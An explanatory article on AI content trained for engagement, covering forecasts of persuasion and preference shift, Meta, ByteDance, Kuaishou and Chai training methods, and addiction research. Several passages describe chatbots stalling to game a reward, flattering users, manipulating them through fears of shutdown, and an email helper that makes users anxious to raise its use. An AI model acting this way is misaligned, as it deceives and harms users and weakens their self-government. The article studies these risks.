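# Engagement-optimised AI content: its effects on human preferences and democratic control

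## What is the concern, and where did it come from?

Engagement-optimised AI content is text, images, video or conversation that an AI system makes or varies, where a company trains the system or selects its output based on how much people use it. For example, a video app could make each clip for a single viewer. The app generates a clip, times how long she watches, and uses that time to make the next one. If she lingers over two neighbours quarrelling, it shows her more quarrels, with different people and settings, and it stops showing her whatever she swipes away. The company decided only that the app should keep showing her whatever she watches longest, so nobody there chose to show her quarrels.

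An app that picks from clips people have already filmed can do some of this too, but it will eventually run out of clips that suit a particular person's taste, while a generator can keep making new ones.

The concern about such products is a chain of four steps:

1. The content becomes hard to put down, and people give it more time than they would choose to.
2. It changes what they want. The claim here is of a preference shift, meaning a lasting change in a person's wants or values, and not just a change in what appears on the screen.
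3. Companies, campaigns or governments turn the same tools to persuasion.
4. Citizens lose democratic control, which is the power to direct, judge and remove those who govern them, using views they formed for themselves.

Each step can fail on its own. People may tire of personalised clips. Someone who watches them for two hours a day may still want the same things as before and just have less time to pursue them. A system that is good at holding people's attention may not be good at changing their votes. And if every party has the same persuasive tools, their efforts may largely cancel out and leave election results about the same. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the next. For example, a finding that people scroll for longer than they intend to does not show whether the content changes their votes.

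### Why attention is the target

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. A company gets these numbers for every user within seconds and at almost no cost. To find out whether users were glad they spent the time, the company would have to ask them, and most people ignore surveys.

A free app makes money by selling advertising space, and it has more to sell the longer people stay. If it shows an advert every three minutes, a viewer who stays for an hour sees twenty and one who leaves after forty-five minutes sees fifteen, so the extra quarter of an hour gives the company a third more space to sell. Subscriptions also give companies a reason to keep people using an app, though less directly, because a subscriber who stops opening it will probably stop paying for it.

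Companies' tools for raising engagement include recommender systems and A/B tests. A recommender system chooses and orders what each user sees. An A/B test shows different versions of something, such as a headline, to random groups of users and compares what they do. Because the headlines are assigned at random, a large enough difference in clicks can be attributed to the headline. But the test can only find the best of the versions somebody has written.

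Reinforcement learning loosens that limit. A system produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely. If the reward is minutes watched, training favours whatever keeps people watching longer. Collecting rewards from live viewers is slow, so a company may first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score (the click rate, for instance) from past records. It then trains the content-making model to produce outputs with higher predicted scores. These predictions can differ from what viers really do. More data helps with that, but not with the further problem that what viewers do can differ from what is good for them.

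Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave a comic example in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), his year-by-year story of the near future. In it, developers reward a chatbot for long conversations and find it blatantly stalling. Slightly embarrassed, they write a better reward. This is an easy case because anyone can see a chatbot stall. The forecasts below are mostly about side effects that are harder for both users and developers to see.

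### The early forecasts

A year earlier, Kokotajlo (2020) had set out the main idea in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. It described several technologies that might wear down people's collective ability to work out what is true. "Analyzers" use focus groups, A/B tests and demographic data to craft propaganda. "Feeders" are the recommender systems that already supply most people with their news. A third tool, then mostly hypothetical, was a chatbot with millions of daily users, which a company keeps optimising for engagement and could later retrain to argue for a government or an ideology. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so that the overall deterioration would not be massive. He gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

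His 2021 story imagined publishers moving from optimising for engagement to optimising for persuasion. Publishers already A/B tested their titles. In the story's 2024, they also test opening paragraphs and fine-tune a language model on the results so that it writes better candidates. Some then keep almost the same system but reward text that moves readers towards opinion X, as measured by random polling, instead of text that brings clicks or sales.

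*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives the fullest argument for expecting machine learning to be especially good at engagement and persuasion. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, argued that both suit the technology because they play out over minutes or hours and give plenty of feedback. An AI that runs a company might wait months to learn whether a decision was sound, whereas one that tries to keep a conversation going gets feedback with the next message.

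She also pointed out that training a model to persuade costs less than training it to explain things correctly. A developer can ask ordinary raters whether a model persuaded them, but needs experts to check its explanations. Models will therefore tend to improve faster at persuading than at explaining correctly, unless somebody pays for the slower work of expert checking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that trains on customers' approval will tend to get a system that tells customers what they want to hear.

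Barnes thought people were hard to persuade in short encounters with strangers, and she doubted that social media had had as much effect as its critics believed. She was more interested in influence that builds over time. Friends and partners probably shape opinions far more than adverts do. No campaign can supply every voter with a friend, but it might be able to supply a companion chatbot, sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Her benchmark for "moderately competent persuasion" was that a person would have an even chance of forming an emotional bond with the AI after some months of free use. The AI would then sway the person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does, and its operator would decide which opinions to influence.

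Her pessimistic scenario builds on that benchmark. After five years, nearly every teenager has tried a romantic chatbot and 30% of young single people talk to one regularly. The conversation is free, but marketers pay to have the companions mention their brands, and the companies research how to keep users attached. After ten years, legislators threaten a law that the companies dislike, and the companies use the companions to sway public opinion. Users come to sympathise with a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down", so the attachment that the companies cultivated for advertising money now gives them political influence.

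Kokotajlo tried a crude version of this in the comments under her post. He asked GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, five times for its view of such a law. It supported regulation twice, opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once. Five runs show very little, but his reasoning doesn't rest on them. It makes the scenario less dependent on bad actors, because chatbots would pick up the theme of frightened machines from public discussion, and if users rewarded the sympathetic version, it would spread without any company having scripted it.

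Barnes also wrote a central and an optimistic scenario. In the central one, assistants learn to give strong arguments for the user's existing position and weak ones for the other side, because that earns the best ratings. In the optimistic one, the law bars romantic chatbots from serving under-18s, and adults are embarrassed to use them. Overall, she judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure, in which capable AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and take power from people. She also estimated that about a quarter of those failures might involve society-wide persuasion. The two figures are compatible because the first treats persuasion as a separate danger and the second treats it as part of a larger one, though Barnes was not sure how to draw the line.

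### The mundane version

One commenter on Barnes's post accepted the argument but found it too dramatic. Using terms from *Persuasion Tools*, the commenter proposed a "mundane" future without charming chatbots. In this future, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, so that one human censor with good software can do what once took hundreds. Journalists, speechwriters, propagandists and the people who build recommender systems also get better tools, and their output becomes about twice as persuasive. In the commenter's invented example, an hour a week of content that pushes an ideology used to move someone two percentile points towards it, and the new content moves them four. The ideologies with the best tools gain ground and grow more dogmatic.

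This version is less vivid and in some ways harder to dismiss. It doesn't require anyone to fall in love with software, and it skips the first two steps of the chain, in which people spend more time on media and come to want different things from life. But it depends heavily on the starting figure. A doubling is alarming if an hour a week really moves people by two points, but matters little if the true figure is close to zero, and Barnes's own doubts about social media suggest it is low. The commenter saw this gap and asked for research that would track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time.

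### Products that create their own demand

The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell approached the concern through harm caused by accident and neglect. Their paper *TASRA* (2023) classifies society-wide risks from AI by who is accountable for them and whether anyone intended the harm. It illustrates the types of risk with short fictional stories, several of which centre on engagement.

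In "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts replies to email and privately explains each draft. When Julia invites the user to a party at eight, the helper drafts a warm reply asking whether nine would be all right. In a private note, it reminds the user about seeing Kevin until 8:30 and adds that Julia doesn't need to know, since she might be jealous or offended. The company trains the helper by counting every sent draft as a success. Users send more drafts when the notes make them nervous, so over time the notes fill up with ways the user might give offence and reasons to keep secrets. A large part of the population becomes anxious about writing to anyone, and it takes years for people to notice the pattern. The makers end up wishing they had asked users how they felt about their email, separately from measuring how much they used the product.

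Critch and Russell call this racketeering, after gangs that sell shopkeepers protection from the gangs themselves. In their sense, a system that earns reward from engagement may learn to create new problems that make its users rely on it more. A gripping video competes with the rest of life by being more fun, but the email helper makes the rest of life harder to manage without it, so the user reasonably comes to want its help. Heavy use would then look like proof of value to anyone who judged by revealed preference, that is, by what people do rather than what they say they want.

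"Harmful A/B Testing" starts from the same mechanism but adds a warning that the company does not act on. X-corp's automated testing system tries different settings to expand the user base, which turns out to grow fastest when users cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit, but the strategy is profitable and changing it never seems convenient. One of them brings in an outside auditor, but the testing system is too opaque for the auditor to prove anything. No law requires X-corp to make the system intelligible, and the company carries on. Critch and Russell classify the email story as a case of results worse than the makers expected, and this one as "willful indifference".

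In these fictional stories, users don't leave, but a real company could not count on that. A rival could sell an email helper that doesn't make people miserable. For the harm to last, users must either not realise that the product is causing their trouble or be unable to quit because their friends and colleagues all still use it. The first condition applies in the email story and the second in the X-corp story.

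### What has come about

Barnes wrote in December 2021, so her five-year scenes are set now and her ten-year scenes in 2031. Kokotajlo's story ended with 2026, and he reviewed it in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He said he had expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by this year, and that the number is already in the billions. The audience that the companion scenario needs therefore exists, though these people use chatbots of every kind and most of them are not looking for a companion.

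Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that sycophancy and greater-than-human persuasion had been abstract worries a few years earlier but had since appeared in products on the market. The only evidence Kokotajlo gave Collier that companies deliberately train chatbots to keep people coming back was a second-hand remark from someone at OpenAI.

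The political half of the forecast has been less accurate. Kokotajlo had imagined the internet of 2026 split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and he now says that he "basically missed" on AI propaganda. Some of it happened, but less than he had feared, though he is very unsure how much less because bot farm operators do not publish their results. He does not believe that AI companies are secretly tilting their chatbots' politics, and notes that no whistleblower has reported it. Racketeering is harder to rule out, because to people inside a company it would look much like a successful feature.

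One reason he and Collier gave for the shortfall bears on Barnes's main argument. To train a system to change minds, a company must measure whether minds have changed and use the result as reward, which is hard to do over the weeks or months that matter. Engagement is easy to measure because the product already records it. Barnes had foreseen the problem and suggested measuring the attitude a person expresses during the conversation instead. But people can agree with a chatbot and still vote as they always have. Her claim that feedback is quick and plentiful is well supported for engagement, but much less so for lasting persuasion.

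## How is AI content trained to hold attention?

Companies can use engagement records to rank existing posts, to train a model that makes new ones, or to predict what a viewer wants and have a model make it. Meta, TikTok's developer ByteDance and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have published results from live products. Their tests of generated content cover adverts, which limits what we can learn from them about entertainment.

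### Ranking what people have already posted

A feed such as Instagram's has too many recent posts for a large model to examine each one whenever a user opens it, so a fast, crude model first cuts them down to a shortlist. A slower model then predicts how long the user would watch each shortlisted post and how likely they are to like it, share it or swipe it away. The system combines these predictions into one score per post, shows the highest-scoring posts first and records what the user does. Engineers train the next version on those records.

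The score depends on how much the company values each action. Suppose the system predicts that she will watch a cooking video for 20 seconds and has a 5% chance of sharing it, and that she will watch a football clip for 30 seconds and has a 1% chance of sharing it. If the company counts a share as worth 300 seconds of watching, the cooking video scores 20 + 15 = 35 and the football clip scores 30 + 3 = 33, so she sees the cooking video first. If a share is worth only 200 seconds, the football clip wins by 32 to 30. Staff set the same share value for all users.

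Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, gave a rare figure for the effect of a single ranking change in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta had just made its largest ever ranking improvement in one release for Reels, Instagram's short videos, with a new model that runs faster and uses more of each person's history. The change raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so if each opened the app only once a day, the increase would mean 3 million extra visits a day.

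Li also said that the time people spend on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, largely because of better recommendations. If the best single release adds 0.15% to sessions, growth on that scale must come from many small changes or from longer visits. It would take about 64 such releases to increase sessions by 10%. A year-on-year comparison is also weaker evidence than an A/B test, because other things change in a year, such as the start of a football World Cup in June.

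Some of the recent gains come from language models. A traditional recommender learns mostly from who else watched a video, so it has little data on new videos. Meta now uses a language model to analyse the topic, tone and other features of every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram. The ranking system can then match a new post to likely viewers before many people have seen it. Li said that over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed are less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Meta also uses AI agents to look for trends and test ranking changes.

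Instagram users can now write instructions to the recommender in ordinary language, and Facebook has a similar feature. This lets people state their preferences, which the system previously had to infer from what they watched. Li's evidence that the Facebook feature works was that more than 80% of the people who engage with it stay, which is itself an engagement measure.

### Adverts rewarded for clicks

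Meta has also trained a model, AdLlama, to write adverts that people are more likely to click on. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the training in unusual detail.

AdLlama suggests ad wordings inside a tool for advertisers. For example, a bookshop owner might type a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, and the tool would offer other versions. She can run up to five, including her own, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. Earlier models in the tool were trained to imitate examples that a larger model or paid writers had produced by following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question", but nobody had checked whether those examples drew more clicks.

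Meta used old adverts to find out what draws clicks. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same advert, keeping the image, title and target audience fixed, so if one text got more clicks per view than another, the wording was probably the reason. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, and assembled about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click rate than the other.

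They then trained a reward model to give every text a score $r$. The scores imply a probability that text A beats text B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at telling similar texts apart.

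On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy is low partly because chance decides many of these comparisons. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so a slightly worse text will often win. Even a weak predictor can be useful to a company that shows a very large number of adverts.

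The last step was reinforcement learning. The model takes an advertiser's text $x$, writes a new version $y$, and learns to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the word probabilities of the model in training, $\pi$, have moved from those of the original, or reference, model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The third is a penalty for length, which Meta added because the model tended to write long adverts. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set how much each penalty counts.

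The drift penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from adverts that people wrote. If the writing model strays far from those, it may produce odd texts that get undeserved high scores. Even with the penalty, scores kept rising with more training, but after a point the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the model, which they chose using a second reward model and a small round of human ratings. Checks like these catch broken text more easily than fluent text that misleads.

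From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The click rate was about 3.3% of views with AdLlama and about 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a plausible range for the increase of just under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

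Both groups had an AI tool, so the test measures what the click reward added to an AI writer, not how AI compares with human copywriters. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each against 16.8, though no more adverts overall. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from that wider choice rather than from better writing.

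Advertisers mostly want sales, but sales are too rare to give a clear signal, so Meta trained AdLlama on clicks instead. The model learned from a single batch of old adverts, and Meta did not feed the model's own adverts back into its training. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing this repeatedly so that the model could discover new formats and keep up with trends.

### From advert text to video

ByteDance has since trained a video system on the results of its own output. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which makes adverts for TikTok. A reasoning model looks at the product and the advertiser's existing footage and picks from more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music, remixing clips or generating new scenes. It then writes a detailed plan for a video generator and editing software to carry out. For new scenes, it can look up the best-performing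 adverts on the platform and imitate their storytelling.

To collect clean data, ByteDance reserved some of TikTok's traffic, attached 12 generated videos to each product and showed them to users at random. It counted only videos with at least 1,000 views, paired the best and worst performers in each group, and collected a million pairs in a month. The reward model trained on these pairs picked the better performer 60.9% of the time. Adding sound to the raw pictures improved the model more than any other addition, and Bu and colleagues noticed that adverts did better when the cuts fell on the beat of the music.

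Training on clicks alone could reward clickbait or videos with visible glitches, so ByteDance trained another reward model on human judgements of quality. That model agreed with people's quality judgements 69.5% of the time, but predicted which of two videos would draw more clicks only 53.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. So people's quality ratings and their clicks overlap only slightly, at least among videos that are already competently made.

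ByteDance combined the two scores, with 60% of the weight on clicks and 40% on quality. The mixed version beat the starting model on predicted clicks in 60.5% of comparisons, almost as often as the version trained on clicks alone (61.0%), and it won on quality in 55.9%, against 51.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, since the reward models that judged the comparisons had also supplied the training signal. But they suggest that a company can add a second goal without giving up much of the first.

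In a live test, click-through was 2.72% higher than for the version not yet trained on feedback. The share of clicks that led to a purchase or another result the advertiser wanted also rose, by 2.63%, so the extra clicks were not just accidental taps or responses to false promises. The earlier move from a largely manual process to the AI system, before any reward training, had raised click-through by more, 3.48%. ByteDance ran both tests in reserved traffic, where adverts do not compete for a place in the feed as they normally would.

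### Making the video a viewer is predicted to want

AdLlama and AgenticGen start from a product, while Kuaishou's system starts from the viewer. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the system joins a recommender to a video generator. Kuaishou's platform has over 400 million daily users, and the company uses the system in its advertising.

A set of codes links the two parts. Kuaishou's software turns each existing video into two short strings of codes, one for content, such as people and topics, and one for style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. Each code comes from a list of 8,192. The first code in each string describes the video roughly and the later ones add detail, so similar videos get similar codes.

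One of the paper's own examples is a woman aged 25 to 34 whose history suggests an interest in life as a young mother, baby care, household goods and bargains. The recommendation model takes her profile and past behaviour and predicts the codes of the video she would want next, in the way that a language model predicts the next word. An ordinary recommender of this type would then search for an existing video with those codes. Kuaishou's system can have a new one made:

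1. A language model turns the codes, along with facts about the product, into a script that specifies each shot, the camera movement and the pace.
2. A visual agent plans the scenes and their timing.
3. An audio agent adds speech and music to fit.
4. An effects agent adds subtitles, transitions and the prompt to buy.
5. The agents review the result and revise it, at most twice.

The three agents are really one model working under different instructions. Training rewards their work with a score of this form:

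$$R = R_{\text{feedback}} - \lambda_q \max(0,\ \tau_q - R_q) - \lambda_a \max(0,\ \tau_a - R_a)$$

User feedback, $R_{\text{feedback}}$, is the main goal. $R_q$ measures video quality and $R_a$ measures how well the video matches the predicted interests. Each has a minimum, $\tau_q$ and $\tau_a$. A video that falls short loses points in proportion to the shortfall, and the weights $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_a$ change during training to limit the shortfalls. Once a video clears both minimums, only more engagement can raise its score. In ByteDance's weighted sum, by contrast, better quality always raises the score.

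"Quality" here means coherent pictures, well-matched sound and tidy effects, not whether the viewer was glad to have watched. The generator learns from clicks, likes, saves and purchases, but these are sparse and slow to arrive, so Kuaishou also trains it on engagement predictions from the ranking models it already runs. If those models overestimate engagement with some kind of video, the generator can learn to make more of it.

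Predicting the codes takes about a tenth of a second, but the agents need about three minutes to make a video, so Kuaishou makes the videos ahead of time and stores them by code. If there is no stored video for the content a viewer seems to want, the system shows her the nearest match and adds the missing video to a queue to be made. Two people with the same predicted codes can get the same video, so in practice the system makes adverts for narrow groups. It is not yet fast enough to make one for a single viewer as she watches, though Cheng and colleagues hope it will be.

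In Kuaishou's A/B tests, the full system earned up to 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong existing recommender. The improved codes alone raised revenue by 0.90%, while the system was still only choosing among existing videos. Personalised video generation and the training that came with it added a little under one percentage point, or about half the gain, although Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to generation.

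All of this concerns adverts, which succeed when viewers tap on them and leave to buy something, whereas an entertainment feed succeeds when viewers stay. Kuaishou measured revenue, which could rise without anyone spending more time in the app. People also mostly see adverts between videos they came to watch, so the test can't show whether they would watch generated videos for a whole evening.

The method could also be used for ordinary, non-advertising videos, which Cheng and colleagues mention as a case where the script-writing model would run without product information. A company would then need to reward watch time or return visits instead of clicks and purchases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described something similar as a plan. On the July 2026 call, he told investors that Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content"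 to what friends and creators post, and that this would make its apps more engaging. He has an interest in this forecast coming true, and he gave no test result to support it.

### Chatbots rewarded for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, showed in 2023 how simple it is to use the quick feedback that Barnes had described. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model to predict signals from users' behaviour, such as whether someone kept talking after a reply. The app then had the chatbot draft several replies to each message and sent one that the reward model scored highly, so the chatbot itself did not need retraining.

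Chai tested this on groups of 10,000 new daily users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%. These effects are far larger than the 0.15% Meta got from its best Reels update or the 6.7% from AdLlama, though the measures differ. Meta's engineers had also been tuning their feeds for years, while Chai began with GPT-J, a small language model that often lost track of the conversation. Picking the best of several drafts would remove a lot of nonsense, and people talk longer to a chatbot that makes sense. Part of the gain may therefore have come from ordinary improvements in quality, and a good modern chatbot is unlikely to gain another 70%.

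The largest AI companies have disclosed less. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering. Those ratings measure approval, which is related to retention but not the same. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that daily users of the Meta AI assistant had risen by 60% since the company rebuilt it around a new model. This shows that Meta tracks daily use and is proud of it, but he did not say that daily use was part of the model's training. Chai's paper is therefore still better evidence for what the technique can do than for how common it is among the most widely used chatbots.

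### How much of the feed is AI content?

Two companies tried offering feeds of only AI video. Meta launched one, called Vibes, in September 2025. A month later, it told investors that retention was looking good and that use was growing quickly week to week, according to TipRanks' *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. New products often grow quickly in their first weeks, so these results are hard to interpret without user numbers.

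OpenAI's attempt is easier to judge because it ended. The company announced a video model and an accompanying app in *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025). In March 2026 it decided to shut the app down, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April.

Reports agree that cost was a reason for Sora's closure. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, wrote that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that needed many servers. 송 (2026), in *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다*, a Korean article drawing on TechCrunch, added that the app struggled to keep users.

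If that is right, it counts against the idea that AI video is hard to put down simply because a model made it. According to Constantin's article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried TikTok as research for Sora, scrolled for three hours one Saturday, called himself addicted and deleted it. TikTok had years of ranking data and a huge supply of videos from other people, while Sora had a new kind of video but far less data and far fewer videos.

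Sora may return as a professional tool. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, summarising The Information's reporting in October, said that OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would sell it to film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself.

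Sora's costs may also help explain why generated video has advanced further in advertising. A company pays for every clip it generates, whereas it can rank existing clips without paying to film them. Adverts bring in money directly, and Kuaishou can spread the cost of a stored advert by showing it to everyone whose codes match.

Most people don't need a special app to see AI video, because users post it to ordinary feeds. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reported that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new accounts were AI content. The figure may be quite different for someone who has used the app for years, because TikTok has no viewing history for new accounts. It also counts videos shown, not minutes watched. A user who swipes past six AI clips and then watches one human-made video for five minutes has been shown mostly AI content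 but has spent most of their time on the human-made video.

A high share would not mean that companies had trained the video models on engagement either. Someone can make fifty clips with an ordinary generator, post them all, see which one the ranking system spreads, and make fifty more like it. The generator doesn't change, but people still end up seeing the clips that held attention. This requires only cheap video and a recommender that quickly finds an audience for new posts, not access to TikTok's data or reinforcement learning.

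## Does it keep people longer than they would choose?

An A/B test can show that a new feed or chatbot keeps people longer, but not whether they are glad it did. Someone who watches videos for three hours may have had a good evening, or may have meant to go to bed after twenty minutes. People might call the app "addictive" in either case, because the word has at least three meanings.

In casual speech, "addictive" often just means that people use something a lot. A novel that keeps a reader up until two in the morning is addictive in this sense, and its publisher may use the word to advertise it.

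Economists use "digital addiction" to mean using digital products more than one intends to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) divides this into habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person plans to cut down and then doesn't. A habit can be harmless or even useful, but if the person also has trouble with self-control, each extra hour makes the next one harder to resist.

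Clinical addiction is narrower than spending longer on something than one would choose. The DSM-5, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which the gambler carries on despite harmful consequences and finds it hard to stop. It does not list social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury nonetheless found Meta and Google negligent in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. The Integrity Institute, which works on the safety of online platforms, treats clinical addiction as one extreme of a spectrum that also includes people who are merely uncomfortable about the time they spend online.

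Surveys about signs of addiction can therefore make addiction look far more common than a clinician would find it to be. When Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,933 American smartphone users in 2020, 84% often or always had at least one of the milder signs and 41% had at least one of the more severe ones. But the survey's list of behaviours included checking the phone straight after waking up, which over 70% of people did. Only 19% felt that their phone made their life worse, and about 42% did not want to change how much they used it.

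Still, about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The concern can apply to them even if they have no disorder, because its first step is only that people give the content more time than they would choose to.

### How longer use can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of online media in which the company wants its users to be happy but can see only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping that somebody would take it away.

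Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every video, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self is hooked, in which case she watches another one without thinking about it. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to go on. It gets an average value $\bar v$ from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Every video also uses up time that would have been worth $W$ to her elsewhere. On average, a visit then has this length and this net value to her:

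$$\text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each line, the first term covers the videos she wants to watch and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough.

For example, say each video lasts a minute, a minute elsewhere is worth 1 point, and a video she wants is worth 1.5. On average she has had enough after 10 videos ($q = 0.9$). If the impulsive self is never hooked ($p = 0$), she stays for 10 minutes and gains 5 points. If the company then finds more gripping videos, which raise $p$ to 0.8, she watches four more on average and loses a point on each. She stays for 14 minutes, and her net gain falls to 1 point.

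The company could instead have found videos that interested her for longer, so that she wanted to watch 14 of them. It would have recorded the same 14-minute stay, but she would have come out 7 points ahead.

If the company keeps making the videos more gripping, her gain reaches zero at 15 minutes. Beyond that point she does better by never opening the app, and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They allow that a video that hooks the impulsive self may also be better by the reflective self's standards, in which case time spent and value can rise together for a while before value starts to fall.

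The model counts only the reflective self's opinion, which is debatable. Someone who says at breakfast that she should have read a book last night may be undervaluing an evening of rest. The model also assumes that users can estimate how much a visit will be worth to them, and so stay away when the app would leave them worse off. People who misjudge this could keep coming back.

Kleinberg and colleagues remark that no party host can engineer chips with great precision to maximise how many of them people eat, but that platforms do something like this when they choose from a vast supply of content. With a video generator, the company can also make the videos it shows. It can use the generator to raise $p$, but also to make videos that are worth more to the viewer.

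A user can also try to teach the system what she wants by refusing the videos that tempt her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a related model in which the reflective self decides whether to start something and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose she spends 30 minutes on celebrity gossip whenever she starts it, but 10 minutes on the language lessons she would rather have. A system that maximises her time will get more of it by offering gossip unless she refuses more than two times in three. Each refusal means giving up some fun now for a benefit that comes only later, so the effort is worthwhile only if she plans far ahead.

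Shirali found that users need to plan much less far ahead if they have an extra button that takes a little effort to press and tells the system they don't want the content. The written instructions that Instagram now accepts could help in the same way if Meta gives them enough weight relative to watch time. Shirali's other examples include a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress.

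### What people do when they can set limits

The best measurement of unwanted use comes from the experiment that included the phone survey, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It took place in 2020, before AI-generated posts were common, so the results are about feeds of human-made content.

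To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. The gap was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. So some of their wish to use the apps had come from recent use, but the effect faded too quickly to count as a lasting change in taste.

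To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. Most of these people could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests they expected to use their apps more than they wanted to without it.

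Allcott and colleagues then used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes the limits saved, mainly because the model includes habit formation. If people use an app less this month, they will want it less next month, so the full effect takes longer to appear than the experiment lasted. Unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured directly, the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger estimate.

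Participants also varied widely around the average. By the model's estimate, 22% lost less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems and 13% lost more than 100.

The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, and the surveys guided them towards limits that matched their stated ideal screen time. A limit tool buried in a phone's settings would probably have done less. But the estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to better match the American population, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. The experiment also included nobody under 18, although children may see a lot of AI content. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, a study in May 2026 found that 97 of 100 TikTok videos under a children's hashtag were machine-generated.

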